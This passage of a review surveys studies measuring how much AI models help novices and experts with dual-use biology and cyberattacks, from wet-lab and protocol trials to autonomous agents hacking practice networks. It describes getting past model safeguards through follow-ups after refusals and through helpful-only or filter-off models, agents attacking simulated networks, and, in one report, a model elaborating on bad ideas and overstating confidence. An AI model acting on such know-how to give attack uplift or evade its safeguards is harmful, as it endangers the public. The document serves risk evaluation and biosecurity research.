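*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much bigger effect with AI models from the same period. "In silico" biology is done on a computer or on paper, while "wet lab" biology is done by hand with real materials. "Dual-use" knowledge can be used for both good and harm.

The study had two groups of participants. Ten people, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and with the internet alone. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long coding task, with or without AI. Together, the two groups were given eight collections of tasks, ranging from multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems to programming work. The longest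 allowed up to 13 hours.

Overall, accuracy was about 5% for novices without AI and just over 17% for novices with it. That is an absolute uplift of about 12 percentage points and a relative uplift of about 3.5 times, though novices with AI were still wrong more than four times in five. Zhang and colleagues report a figure of 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The two percentages suggest that this is a ratio of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), which is how the paper labels the interval.

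AI improved scores on seven of the eight collections. On the eighth, a long virology task, the internet group scored 58% and the AI group 53%, a difference small enough to be chance. The organisers had given everyone the key research paper for that task, and Zhang and colleagues think this removed the need to find the right information, which is where AI helps most. The organisers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is hard to interpret.

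Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four collections for which the researchers had expert scores. On questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. On practical questions about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% with the internet and 41.3% with AI, while experts scored 31.0%. Experts did better on molecular biology, scoring 32.5% to the 25.3% of novices with AI.

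The comparison favored the novices, who had up to an hour and a half for each question, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes. The experts also worked without AI, so the scores do not show whether a novice with a model would match an expert who has one too.

AI models working alone often did better than the novices using them. On the molecular biology questions, the models scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of novices with AI. On LAB-Bench, a published test of practical research skills, the models scored 60.5% and novices with AI scored 42.2%. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a public collection of very hard questions, where novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But a few participants had found some of those questions posted online in full, and the team stopped collecting data on that test early, so the result is weak evidence that novices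 add anything to what the model can do alone.

If a novice uses only half of what a model can do, an agent that needs less from its user might help that novice more than a chatbot does. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Deferring is sensible when the model is usually better than its user, but it can waste a week of laboratory work when the model is wrong.

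The study also offers some evidence on how much safeguards reduce uplift. Nearly 90% of the participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This figure includes people who did not mention the subject, so it is weaker evidence than if they had all said it was easy.

Most of these results depend on the ten people in the first set, who together attempted about 200 written questions. Their answers are weaker evidence about novices in general than answers from 200 different people would be. The gap between 5% and 17% is still wide, and it appeared across many kinds of question.

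### Why bench results lag behind

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity (2026)*, a review of the field, compares these two trials and concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. Both teams offered much the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so better models cannot explain the difference. Part of the difference comes from how the teams measured success. Zhang and colleagues scored each task separately, while Hong and colleagues counted a success only when someone had completed three difficult tasks, each with many steps, so a single mistake could lead to failure even after weeks of good advice.

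Hands-on skill, which researchers call tacit knowledge, is the most familiar explanation. People pick it up by practice or by watching someone else and find it hard to put into words, as with judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups in Hong's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because a video can show a movement that text can only describe. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

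Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, warn against relying on inexperience for protection in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They argue from their own and their colleagues' years in laboratories that biological misuse may require only basic skills. Hong's trial partly supports them. The team had expected growing cells to be hard for beginners because it depends on tacit knowledge, yet 55% of the internet group taught themselves to do it, so the barrier to that task was low even without AI. Most people in both groups failed the later tasks, however, so the trial does not show that inexperience stops mattering.

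Novices may also ask poor questions. Experts write the questions in most biology benchmarks, using technical language and including the relevant details. A beginner may not know which details are relevant. In Hong's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could interpret images. The data do not show that using the models more would have helped. The heaviest users did no better at growing cells than the lightest, and uploading more images was not associated with better results either.

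Novices also cannot spot some errors. In the computer-based study, among novices who said they were 100% sure of an answer, those with AI scored about 45% on average and those without AI about 35%. In a laboratory, a novice may find out that a suggestion was bad only when an experiment fails, and even then may blame their own technique.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) show how much this could have affected Hong's result. They and their colleagues at SecureBio and RAND went back to the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task, the only task where the AI group did worse. Before starting any bench work, participants had to choose the right materials from a supplied set, a problem that a person or a model can solve entirely on a computer.

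Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people in the AI group had actually used in their last attempt. Of the 60 who had requested materials, 27 had used the wrong materials and another four had used the wrong method, which left 29 with a plan that could have worked. Only 12 of the 77 people in the group succeeded, but they were 41% of those 29. The original analysis had found that 56 of the 60 requested the correct materials, though many of them had requested wrong ones too. The 12 successes were only 21% of those 56, which made it look as though clumsy bench work had stopped most of the group.

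If better advice had given all 60 a workable plan and they had succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 people would have completed the task. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. The estimate is probably too high, because people who found a workable plan despite bad advice were likely also more careful or more able at the bench. Even so, some failures that looked like a lack of hand skill came from wrong advice that participants could not recognise, and developers can fix wrong advice faster than people can acquire hand skill.

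### What has changed since 2025

All three studies tested chatbots from 2025 or earlier. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes the team found in the transcripts, and handle badly written questions much better. They think a new trial could find more uplift.

Nobody appears to have published one. Righetti explains part of the delay in a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Hong's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while the participants were still in the laboratory. Righetti proposes a trial about every six months, with several models tested together, to check whether the quicker benchmarks still predict what people can do. He warns that trials may understate the risk outside the laboratory, because a determined person has longer than eight weeks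 to learn how to use a model well, and other developers may build tools around it that make it more useful.

The newer studies measure what AI can do, but they don't compare people who have it with people who don't. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that leading agents now match or exceed human experts on a set of tasks that combine biology with programming. Zhang and colleagues had also given these tasks to novices. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a test of how well agents interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. Interpreting raw data is closer to the help that a struggling beginner needs, because real experiments produce blurred images and conflicting readings. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes an evaluation of how much of a laboratory workflow OpenAI's latest model can carry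 out by itself in simulation.

Given these results, a novice with a 2026 agent would likely make fewer planning errors than Hong's participants did. The results provide much less evidence about hands-on work, some of which robots could do. In the experiments behind *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for laboratory robots and instruments, while the researchers designed the experiments and worked at the bench. A novice working alone is unlikely to own such equipment or know which experiment to design, so help of this kind will probably reach trained people in well-equipped laboratories first.

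## Tests with trained biologists

If AI help in the laboratory reaches trained people first, it matters how much they gain from it. AI developers have mostly tried to measure this through written tests. They ask biologists, usually with doctorates, to write a detailed plan for difficult laboratory work, giving some of them a model and the others only the internet. Specialists then mark the plans against a rubric, a list of the points that a good plan must cover. Some rubrics also list critical failures, any one of which would ruin the whole procedure even if the plan earned most of the marks.

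The biologists in these tests often use a "helpful-only" model, a version without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. The results show what someone could do after getting past the safeguards, and an ordinary customer would get less help.

*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (OpenAI, 2024) reports an early test of this kind on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students with some experience. Compared with the internet alone, access to GPT-4 added 0.88 points for accuracy and 0.82 for completeness to the experts' scores, each on a ten-point scale. It added 0.25 and 0.41 to the students' scores. This is one of the few studies to give the same test to people with different amounts of training, and the experts gained more on both measures. But the effects were not statistically significant, and the difference between the groups' gains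 is even less certain than the gains themselves, because chance affects both.

Other early studies found less. In a RAND exercise from the same year, 36 people with varying levels of expertise did about equally well with and without a model, though they used public models that sometimes refused to help. Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, asked biologists with graduate training to predict the consequences of something outside their specialty. Those with a model did slightly worse, though the difference was again not significant, and false information from the model misled some of them. A doctorate in biology doesn't help much with spotting errors in a part of biology the person has never studied.

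### Anthropic's protocol trials

Anthropic has published a longer series of results. To test Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, it asked biologists with doctorates to work out the steps for reconstructing a hard-to-make virus. The consulting firm Deloitte designed the trial and the rubric. Ten people used the model and 11 had only the internet. The model's system card, the safety report a developer publishes with a new model, compares the result with those for two earlier models.

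| Model | Average score with AI (out of 1) | Control group's score | Relative uplift | Critical failures with AI (out of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 1.32 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 1.82 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 1.97 | 5.8 |

The control scores in the table are the scores with AI divided by the relative uplift. They show that absolute uplift rose from about 22 percentage points with Opus 4 to about 33 with Opus 4.5, much faster than relative uplift did. The control group also did better in the Opus 4.5 trial, which Anthropic attributes to both groups having four days instead of the two allowed in the Opus 4 trial.

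Anthropic said in advance that it would treat a relative uplift above 2, or an average below 4.5 critical failures, as an important signal. Opus 4.5's relative uplift was just under 2, and would have reached 2 if one of the ten people using it had scored about 0.1 higher.

In April 2026, Anthropic ran a similar trial of Claude Mythos Preview, in which 12 people used the model and six had only the internet. Everyone had 16 working hours over three days. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical failures and did significantly better than the control group. Nobody produced a complete protocol. The best protocol had two critical failures, and all but two of the protocols had at least four.

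The card gives the average scores only in a chart. Readers estimate about 0.64 for the Mythos Preview group, but they disagree about the control group. One reading is 0.37, while *Section 2*, a set of online notes on the card, gives 0.27. The relative uplift is about 1.7 with the higher control score and 2.4 with the lower one, so Mythos Preview passed the mark of 2 that Opus 4.5 missed only if the lower reading is right. Neither ratio is very precise, because one of the groups had only six people.

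Anthropic had also tightened its threshold for critical failures. It now required an average below 1.8 to call the result notable, on the grounds that the protocol was already published. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3, which would have met the older threshold of 4.5. There is a reasonable case for the stricter threshold, since a single critical failure would probably make a protocol fail, and Anthropic had warned in the Opus 4.5 card that it might revise its thresholds. But a reader who looked only at whether each model passed would miss the improvement.

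People using Claude Opus 4.6, which came between the two, averaged 6.6 critical failures, worse than the 5.6 that the Mythos Preview card gives for the older Opus 4.5. (The Opus 4.5 card gives 5.8.) The Opus 4.6 group had one day less, and each group had only ten people, so this probably does not mean that the newer model was worse. It suggests that a difference of one failure between models is weak evidence that one is better.

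Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write the protocol five times as an agent, with no biologist involved. It averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the biologists who used the same model. Zhang and colleagues had found that novices often did worse than the model they were using, but on this task a doctorate seems to have been enough for people to roughly match it.

### Biologists and specialists

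The people in these trials were experts in biology with doctorates, but they had no background in biological weapons or in defending against them, so they were close to beginners at the particular task. Anthropic separately asked more than a dozen specialists, including virologists and biosecurity researchers, to work through threat scenarios with Mythos Preview and rate how much it helped from 0 to 4. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. A 3 is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 is like having rare insights from a world leader in the subject.

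The median rating was 2. Two of the biology specialists gave a 3 and nobody gave a 4. The specialists valued the model's speed and breadth, and said it could compress weeks of reading across several disciplines into one session. They also found that it tended to suggest complicated approaches over simple ones and to elaborate on bad ideas instead of challenging them, and that it sounded equally confident about established steps and speculation.

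Several specialists independently concluded that the model helps most where the user knows least. That would support the view that novices gain most, but one specialist noted that the benefit might be partly an illusion, because people have trouble recognising errors outside their own field. The trials had no control group of specialists doing the same exercise without the model, so they can't show how much of the benefit is real.

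Anthropic ran a second trial that allows a rough comparison between specialists and other biologists. Ten biologists with doctorates had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and outside experts graded the results. The graders judged no plan to be both likely to succeed and greatly improved by the model's help. The specialists, by contrast, could consistently produce largely feasible scenarios. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the model multiplies abilities people already have. The results are equally consistent with the simpler explanation that specialists can make such plans without much help. Anthropic itself assumes that experts already have access to credible routes to catastrophic harm, so it gives more weight to their ratings of how much the model helped than to their ratings of feasibility.

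### The models of late 2026

Anthropic became less sure of its conclusions as its models improved. It still judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for help with novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* adds that Claude Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

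Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and kept several of the same weaknesses, which limit how far it can stand in for scarce human experts.

The newest results are for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main findings from their system card. An exercise about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another about rare earths each had 16 participants. The best report came from a team of bacteriophage experts. No report for any model so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

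The gain in speed was much larger. Graders estimated that people without Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the reports written with it, compared with 8.4 days for the reports written with Opus 5.5. The participants had 16 hours, so if the graders are right, Mythos 5.2 let people do about three weeks' work in two working days. However, the 15 days is the graders' estimate, not the time a control group took.

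Of the 32 participants, 27 said that they could not have finished within the 16 hours without the model. An attacker doesn't have to finish in 16 hours, so this result is less dramatic than it sounds. Under a short deadline, working faster can determine whether someone succeeds, but without one, the value of speed depends on who is doing the work. Someone with months to spare may not care about saving two weeks, while a team that has to try many approaches saves two weeks on each one.

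Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of the threshold for novel weapons. He doubts that this kind of test would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability, and he wants Anthropic to explain what result would have changed its decision. That request seems fair, because a feasibility score of 3 out of 10 is hard to interpret without knowing what score would have caused alarm. The protocol trials did have thresholds readers could check, even if those thresholds changed.

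OpenAI's recent publications on biology put more weight on what models can do by themselves. *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* describes a model for vetted scientists and evaluates it on benchmarks in areas such as medicinal chemistry and help with laboratory protocols. In November 2026, OpenAI published a test of 100 routine laboratory tasks that also measures agents working alone. Google's 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro compared the model with expert virologists on a benchmark. None of these evaluations measures uplift. A model could outscore experts and still add little to what they can do if it mostly answers correctly what they already know.

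### Why a small gain for an expert could matter more

Much of the concern about experts comes from how little extra help they need. Anthropic's rubric lists 18 critical failures. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose they are equally likely and independent, though they certainly aren't. Someone who averages 4.3 failures then has about a 76% chance of avoiding each one, and a 0.76^18, or about 0.7%, chance of avoiding them all. Now suppose a specialist already knows how to avoid 12 of the failures and depends on equally good advice from the model for the other six. The specialist's chance of avoiding all 18 is 0.76^6, or about 19%, because the model's advice has to be right about only six of them.

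If a better model brought the average down to 1.8 failures, Anthropic's newer mark, both people would avoid each possible failure 90% of the time. The non-specialist's chance of success would rise from 0.7% to 15%, and the specialist's from 19% to 53%. The non-specialist would gain more in relative terms (about 21 times against less than three), but the specialist would gain more in percentage points (34 against 14). Only the specialist would be more likely to succeed than fail.

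On this view, AI will make specialists dangerous first, and trials with novices will show a problem only later. Agents could strengthen the argument. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a post by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black for the research organisation GovAI, argues that agents can make experts more capable as well as everyone else, because an expert can use them to generate and test far more designs. A novice could start the same search, but would have more trouble judging which results were worth pursuing.

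The argument is weaker if the model can do the whole job. Mythos Preview wrote protocols about as well alone as it did with a biologist. If a later model could write a flawless protocol unaided, a novice could get it as soon as an expert could. The expert's lead would then come from laboratory skill, equipment and access to materials. How long experts stay ahead therefore depends partly on whether they keep improving on the model's work. The existing trials give mixed evidence on this: biologists with doctorates added little to the protocols, but specialists did much better than those biologists at planning scenarios.

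There are also far fewer experts than science graduates, as Righetti's epidemic model took into account, so a gain among experts has to be much larger or more dangerous to add as much risk. If Schneier is right about professional norms, the number of experts who would attempt an attack is smaller still. Neither point rules out a serious attack by an expert. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters was a trained insider, and a very capable attacker needs to succeed only once. But most of the added risk could still come from the graduates, as in Righetti's scenario, even if AI had made a few experts dangerous years earlier.

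How much an expert gains also depends on the baseline. Anthropic says it measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, when models were much weaker, while the control groups in its protocol trials had only the internet. Neither baseline includes the colleagues a working scientist can consult, so these trials may overstate how much a model adds for a well-connected expert and understate it for one who has to work in secret and cannot ask anyone.

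### Who marks the work

Developers run most of these tests on their own models, with some outside help. Deloitte wrote the rubric for the protocol trial, and outside experts graded the scenarios. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentions testing before release by external evaluators, including METR. But the developer chooses the tasks, sets the pass marks, decides which results to publish and makes the final judgement about its own product. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, urges the company to develop new tests with third parties, run larger tests with people and commission independent risk assessments.

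Larger groups would help as much as independence. Most of the groups in Anthropic's protocol trials had six to 12 people, and qualified biologists are expensive and hard to recruit. With so few participants, chance or a change in the time limit can shift the averages as much as a new model does.

### No experts at the bench

All these results concern plans. Anthropic notes that even a protocol with a perfect score would leave a large gap between plan and finished experiment, because the laboratory work in its trial is difficult even for experts. Measuring that gap would take a trial in which experienced biologists do the laboratory work themselves, with and without AI.

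Nobody seems to have published a controlled wet-lab trial of AI uplift with trained biologists. A literature search in mid-2026 found 11 trials of biological uplift. Only two of them, Hong's trial and the Los Alamos pilot, took place in a wet lab, and both tested novices. The newer laboratory studies are not controlled trials, because they have no comparison group of scientists without AI. Anthropic says it is supporting longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skill.

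The missing trial would help assess biological threats and also test a common explanation for why novices gained so little in the laboratory, which is that they had poor manual skills and chose their questions badly. If that is right, experienced biologists should gain more from the same model. If the main problem was the models' advice, experts might also gain little, or gain mainly because they could tell which advice to ignore.

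Such a trial could use harmless materials, as Hong's did, but it would need to set a harder task or time the participants, so that the experts had room to improve. It would also have to be fairly large. If half of the experts succeeded without AI and 80% succeeded with it, the trial would need about 40 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than three times the number who used Mythos Preview in the protocol trial.

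## Trials and agent tests in computer security

Computer security has come closer than biology to a trial that gives the same practical tasks to people of different skill levels. Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND ran a trial with 157 participants for the UK's AISI. The institute wanted to know about attackers below expert level, so the participants ranged from novices to technically skilled people, some with a background in security. Half worked without AI, and half could use leading AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

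RAND set three "attack chains", each a series of questions that leads participants through a practice attack. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Among those who finished, AI also sped up novices more (2.2 times, against 1.4 for technical participants). Most of the differences in completion were not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in speed.

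These figures fit the view that novices gain most, but support it only weakly. If half of the participants were novices, about 40 novices had AI and 40 did not, and an 18-point gap between groups of that size has a margin of error of roughly 20 points. The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less certain, because it depends on a 13-point difference between two uncertain gains. The technical participants may also have had less room to improve on the easiest chain. Nearly everyone failed the other two chains, so only the easiest could show much about who gains more.

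### Onboarding and refusals

Novices gained most on the first questions of a chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation that let them get started. "Execution" uplift would instead have improved their chances at every stage.

Onboarding does little for someone who then reaches a step they cannot do, as in the earlier example of a five-step attack. But it could lead more people to try, and to keep trying for longer. RAND advises AI developers to avoid enabling new would-be attackers, and tells company security teams to prepare for attackers who persist for longer. The trial cannot show how large either effect would be, because everyone in it had already agreed to take part.

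A smaller experiment also found partial progress. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight simple attack scenarios, and those who had code from AI models got nearly one step further on average.

Refusals hindered some participants in the RAND trial. Of the participants with AI, half had a model refuse at least one request, and a fifth needed three or more follow-ups after a refusal. Hong and colleagues switched the filters off for their biology trial, so their results are closer to what someone with an unrestricted model could do, while RAND's are closer to what an ordinary customer experienced in 2025.

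Refusals may also affect novices more than other users. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 people, mostly undergraduates, who had an AI assistant during a 24-hour hacking contest. People with little or no experience of using AI for security problems made up just over half of the group, but their chats contained 91% of the errors caused by safeguards. One of these novices had asked the assistant outright for a target's social security number. If clumsy requests attract more refusals, a trial with safeguards on will underestimate how much a novice could gain from a model without them.

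### From assisted people to autonomous agents

RAND then gave the same challenges to an agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, and reported in June 2026 that the agent had solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy access to in April 2026. The researchers wrote simple prompts that showed no real knowledge of security, and stepped in only when a process had stopped responding.

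No novices took part in the retest, so it does not show how many could install the agent and keep it running. RAND expects that barrier to fall quickly, partly because a chatbot can help with the installation. In one case, an agent also built on a different model's earlier progress against the same target, which saved time and money. These limitations are small compared with the change since the first trial.

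When an agent does the whole job, the user's skill explains much less of the result. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability *m* whoever is using it, and a person working alone succeeds with probability *p*. The person's absolute uplift is *m* − *p*. If *m* is 95%, a novice who would have succeeded 5% of the time gains 90 percentage points, and a technical person who would have succeeded 40% of the time gains 55. The novice gains more only because they started lower, and both now succeed equally often. On RAND's harder chains, *p* was close to zero for both groups, so an agent that always succeeds would raise both groups' success rates by almost 100 percentage points.

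RAND's second study used newer models than its first and also let them work as agents. The contest that Tang and colleagues studied helps to separate the effects of these two changes. They ran 12 agents on the same 17 new challenges that the students faced, using the same three Claude models that the students' assistant offered. The best agent scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams, in about four hours of running time and for about $95. Since the students had the same models, Tang and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck was often the students themselves, who wrote poor prompts and left out information the model needed.

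The comparison is imperfect because the agents had up to three attempts at each challenge and more than half of the contestants had not joined the study. The best agent's score dropped to 1,100 when it ran on the weakest of the three models, so working as an agent helps only if the model is good enough to direct itself.

The students were already handing much of the work to the assistant. Most often, they pasted in a whole challenge and asked it to solve it. They rejected fewer than 1% of the commands it suggested, and typically returned the output 23 seconds later. The person who wrote the challenges looked through some of the chats and thought the students were mostly serving as an interface between the model and the computer, which an agent doesn't need.

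Some of the skill required moves from the user to whoever builds the agent. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), ten professionals and several agents looked for weaknesses in a live university network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS, an agent system the researchers had built, outperformed nine of the ten professionals. It found nine genuine flaws, and 82% of its reports were valid. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional. Existing agent systems did worse than most of the professionals, so at the end of 2025 a team that could build good scaffolding still had an advantage over people who used existing systems. RAND's retest a few months later needed only a standard commercial product, although its targets were practice systems that nobody was using or defending.

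### How much models can do alone

AISI tracks autonomous ability with "time horizons". It estimates how long each of its practice tasks would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds with a given reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, succeeded 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, shows that the length of cyber task models could complete half the time grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI estimated that this length was doubling roughly every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The revision raises the implied annual growth from about 2.8-fold to almost sixfold. A separate study by Lyptus Research, summarised in The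 Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, gives a doubling time of 5.7 months for the period since 2024.

Two models from the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than even the faster trend predicted. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks, which take experts eight to 12 hours, on every attempt. The estimates for tasks this long are uncertain because AISI had only six of them and had timed human experts on only a few. AISI also limits how much computing a model may use on each task, so the results understate what the models can do.

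People disagree about whether this was a sudden jump. Meserole (2026), executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, told a US House committee in *The AI Security Landscape* that the new models followed a long-standing trend and should not have surprised anyone. His main evidence is a benchmark of general software engineering, on which Mythos scored 93%, slightly above what researchers had forecast in early 2025. A percentage score has little room to show a jump once models are near the top, and skill at software engineering is only part of skill at hacking. AISI's measure is more relevant to attacks, but AISI thought it was too early to tell whether the two models marked the start of a faster trend.

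Results from cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish, suggest that progress has stayed fast. The Last Ones imitates a small, weakly defended company network and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Cooling Tower is a second range from the same period. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a harder network with stronger security and no planted way in.

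| Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI and a security company spent five months building the test, Zero Energy. AISI's chief executive said they had expected it to last much longer. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing to complete it, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

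Even an OC1 operation, with its $1,000 budget, could afford several of these runs. But it could not buy quite what AISI tested, because the models had their cyber safeguards switched off and developers restrict access to some of their strongest systems. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network.

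### What practice networks leave out

A security team is the most important thing missing from these tests. In a real company, people and software look for signs of an intruder and can stop an attack before it finishes. AISI's earlier ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alert, so a model could make mistakes that set off alerts and still succeed. RAND argues that future tests need active defenders, but admits that such tests will be much more complex and expensive, and that their results will depend on how good the defenders are.

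Avoiding detection may be harder for AI models than breaking in. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on several sets of tasks. On long, multi-stage operations, GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On short tasks, it scored 100% both at attacking simulated networks and at finding and exploiting flaws, but 52% at evasion, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. There were only 22 short tasks across all three subjects, so the evasion sample is small, but the result stands out because almost everything else improved.

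Irregular also tested both models on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and its predecessor solved 34. Neither solved any "elite" challenges, and Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. However, the difficulty labels are Irregular's predictions and do not reliably show which challenges are harder for a model. GPT-6 Astra did better on the "hard" challenges (39%) than on the "medium" ones (30%).

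Practice challenges also supply the target. A real criminal has to find a victim who is both vulnerable and worth attacking, and an intelligence service may need to get into one particular ministry, however good its defences are. The challenges leave out the end of an attack too. In a hacking contest, the competitor wins by finding a hidden piece of text. A thief who has copied a company's records still has to work out which are valuable, find a buyer or negotiate a ransom, and collect the money without getting caught.

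Experienced people probably keep an edge in this work, but the evidence is thin. The best support so far is the benchmark that Kaplan cited, on which expert-style guidance roughly doubled the best system's success rate. Guidance can make that much difference only when the agent often fails without it. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time, so an expert could have made it faster or cheaper but not more successful. If agents keep improving, experts will contribute less to breaking in, and any lasting advantage will have to come from choosing targets, staying hidden and using what they steal. Models can help with some of that too, as they did when the attacker in the South Korean case wanted to sell the data.

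### Skilled and unskilled users of the same AI

The contest studied by Tang and colleagues offers the most direct comparison of skilled and unskilled people using the same AI. They asked participants about their security knowledge and AI experience. Those with more AI experience succeeded at 62% of the tasks they brought to the assistant, compared with 27% for those with less. The assistant also made errors more often for beginners. The highest scorers generally had both security knowledge and AI experience. Of the people with neither, 85% solved at most one challenge.

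People who knew little about security but were used to working with AI did surprisingly well. Nearly two-thirds of them earned middling or high scores, and 91% solved several challenges. This is limited evidence that skill with AI can partly replace skill in security, because Tang and colleagues measured AI experience by how many security challenges people said they had solved with AI. These people therefore had more practice at hacking than their label implies. The groups were also small, and only three people were classed as security experts.

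The chats show more clearly what expertise added. The experts told the assistant what they thought was going on, noticed odd details and passed on the results that mattered. People who knew less kept following a wrong idea or repeatedly asked for the whole solution. One participant with no experience did much better, finishing second among the complete beginners, by asking the assistant to explain things and using what they learned in the next request.

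In a far larger contest, Hack The Box, a hacking competition platform, compared 120 teams using AI agents under human supervision with 958 teams that used no AI. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that the AI teams' advantage in solving challenges was greatest among lower-ranked teams. The advantage was 3.2-fold across all participants but only 1.69-fold among the top 5%. The title of SecurityBrief's article on the same contest, *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), suggests the opposite.

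The headlines differ largely because the teams rank differently by success than by speed. The top AI teams were three to four times faster than the top human teams, but AI teams overall were slightly slower than human teams. "Hinders" is hard to reconcile with the solve rates, since the weaker AI teams still solved more than the weaker human teams. The best human team completed all 36 challenges, and the best AI team completed 32.

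Neither headline establishes who gains most from AI. Teams chose whether to use it, and people who enter a contest with their own agents may be more skilled than the average competitor. Hack The Box also sorted teams into skill levels by their results, which AI had already affected, so a team of beginners with an excellent agent would have counted as elite.

Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial that gives the same modern agent to both novices and professionals and sets them against active defenders. Such a trial would need to record more than break-ins, for example how long each group stayed undetected, whether they recognised which files mattered, and what they did when the defenders responded. If the novices did as well as the professionals, much of the case for a continuing expert advantage would disappear. A large advantage for the professionals would show that RAND's retest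 measured only the part of an attack where skill no longer mattered.

### Cheaper models and repeated attempts

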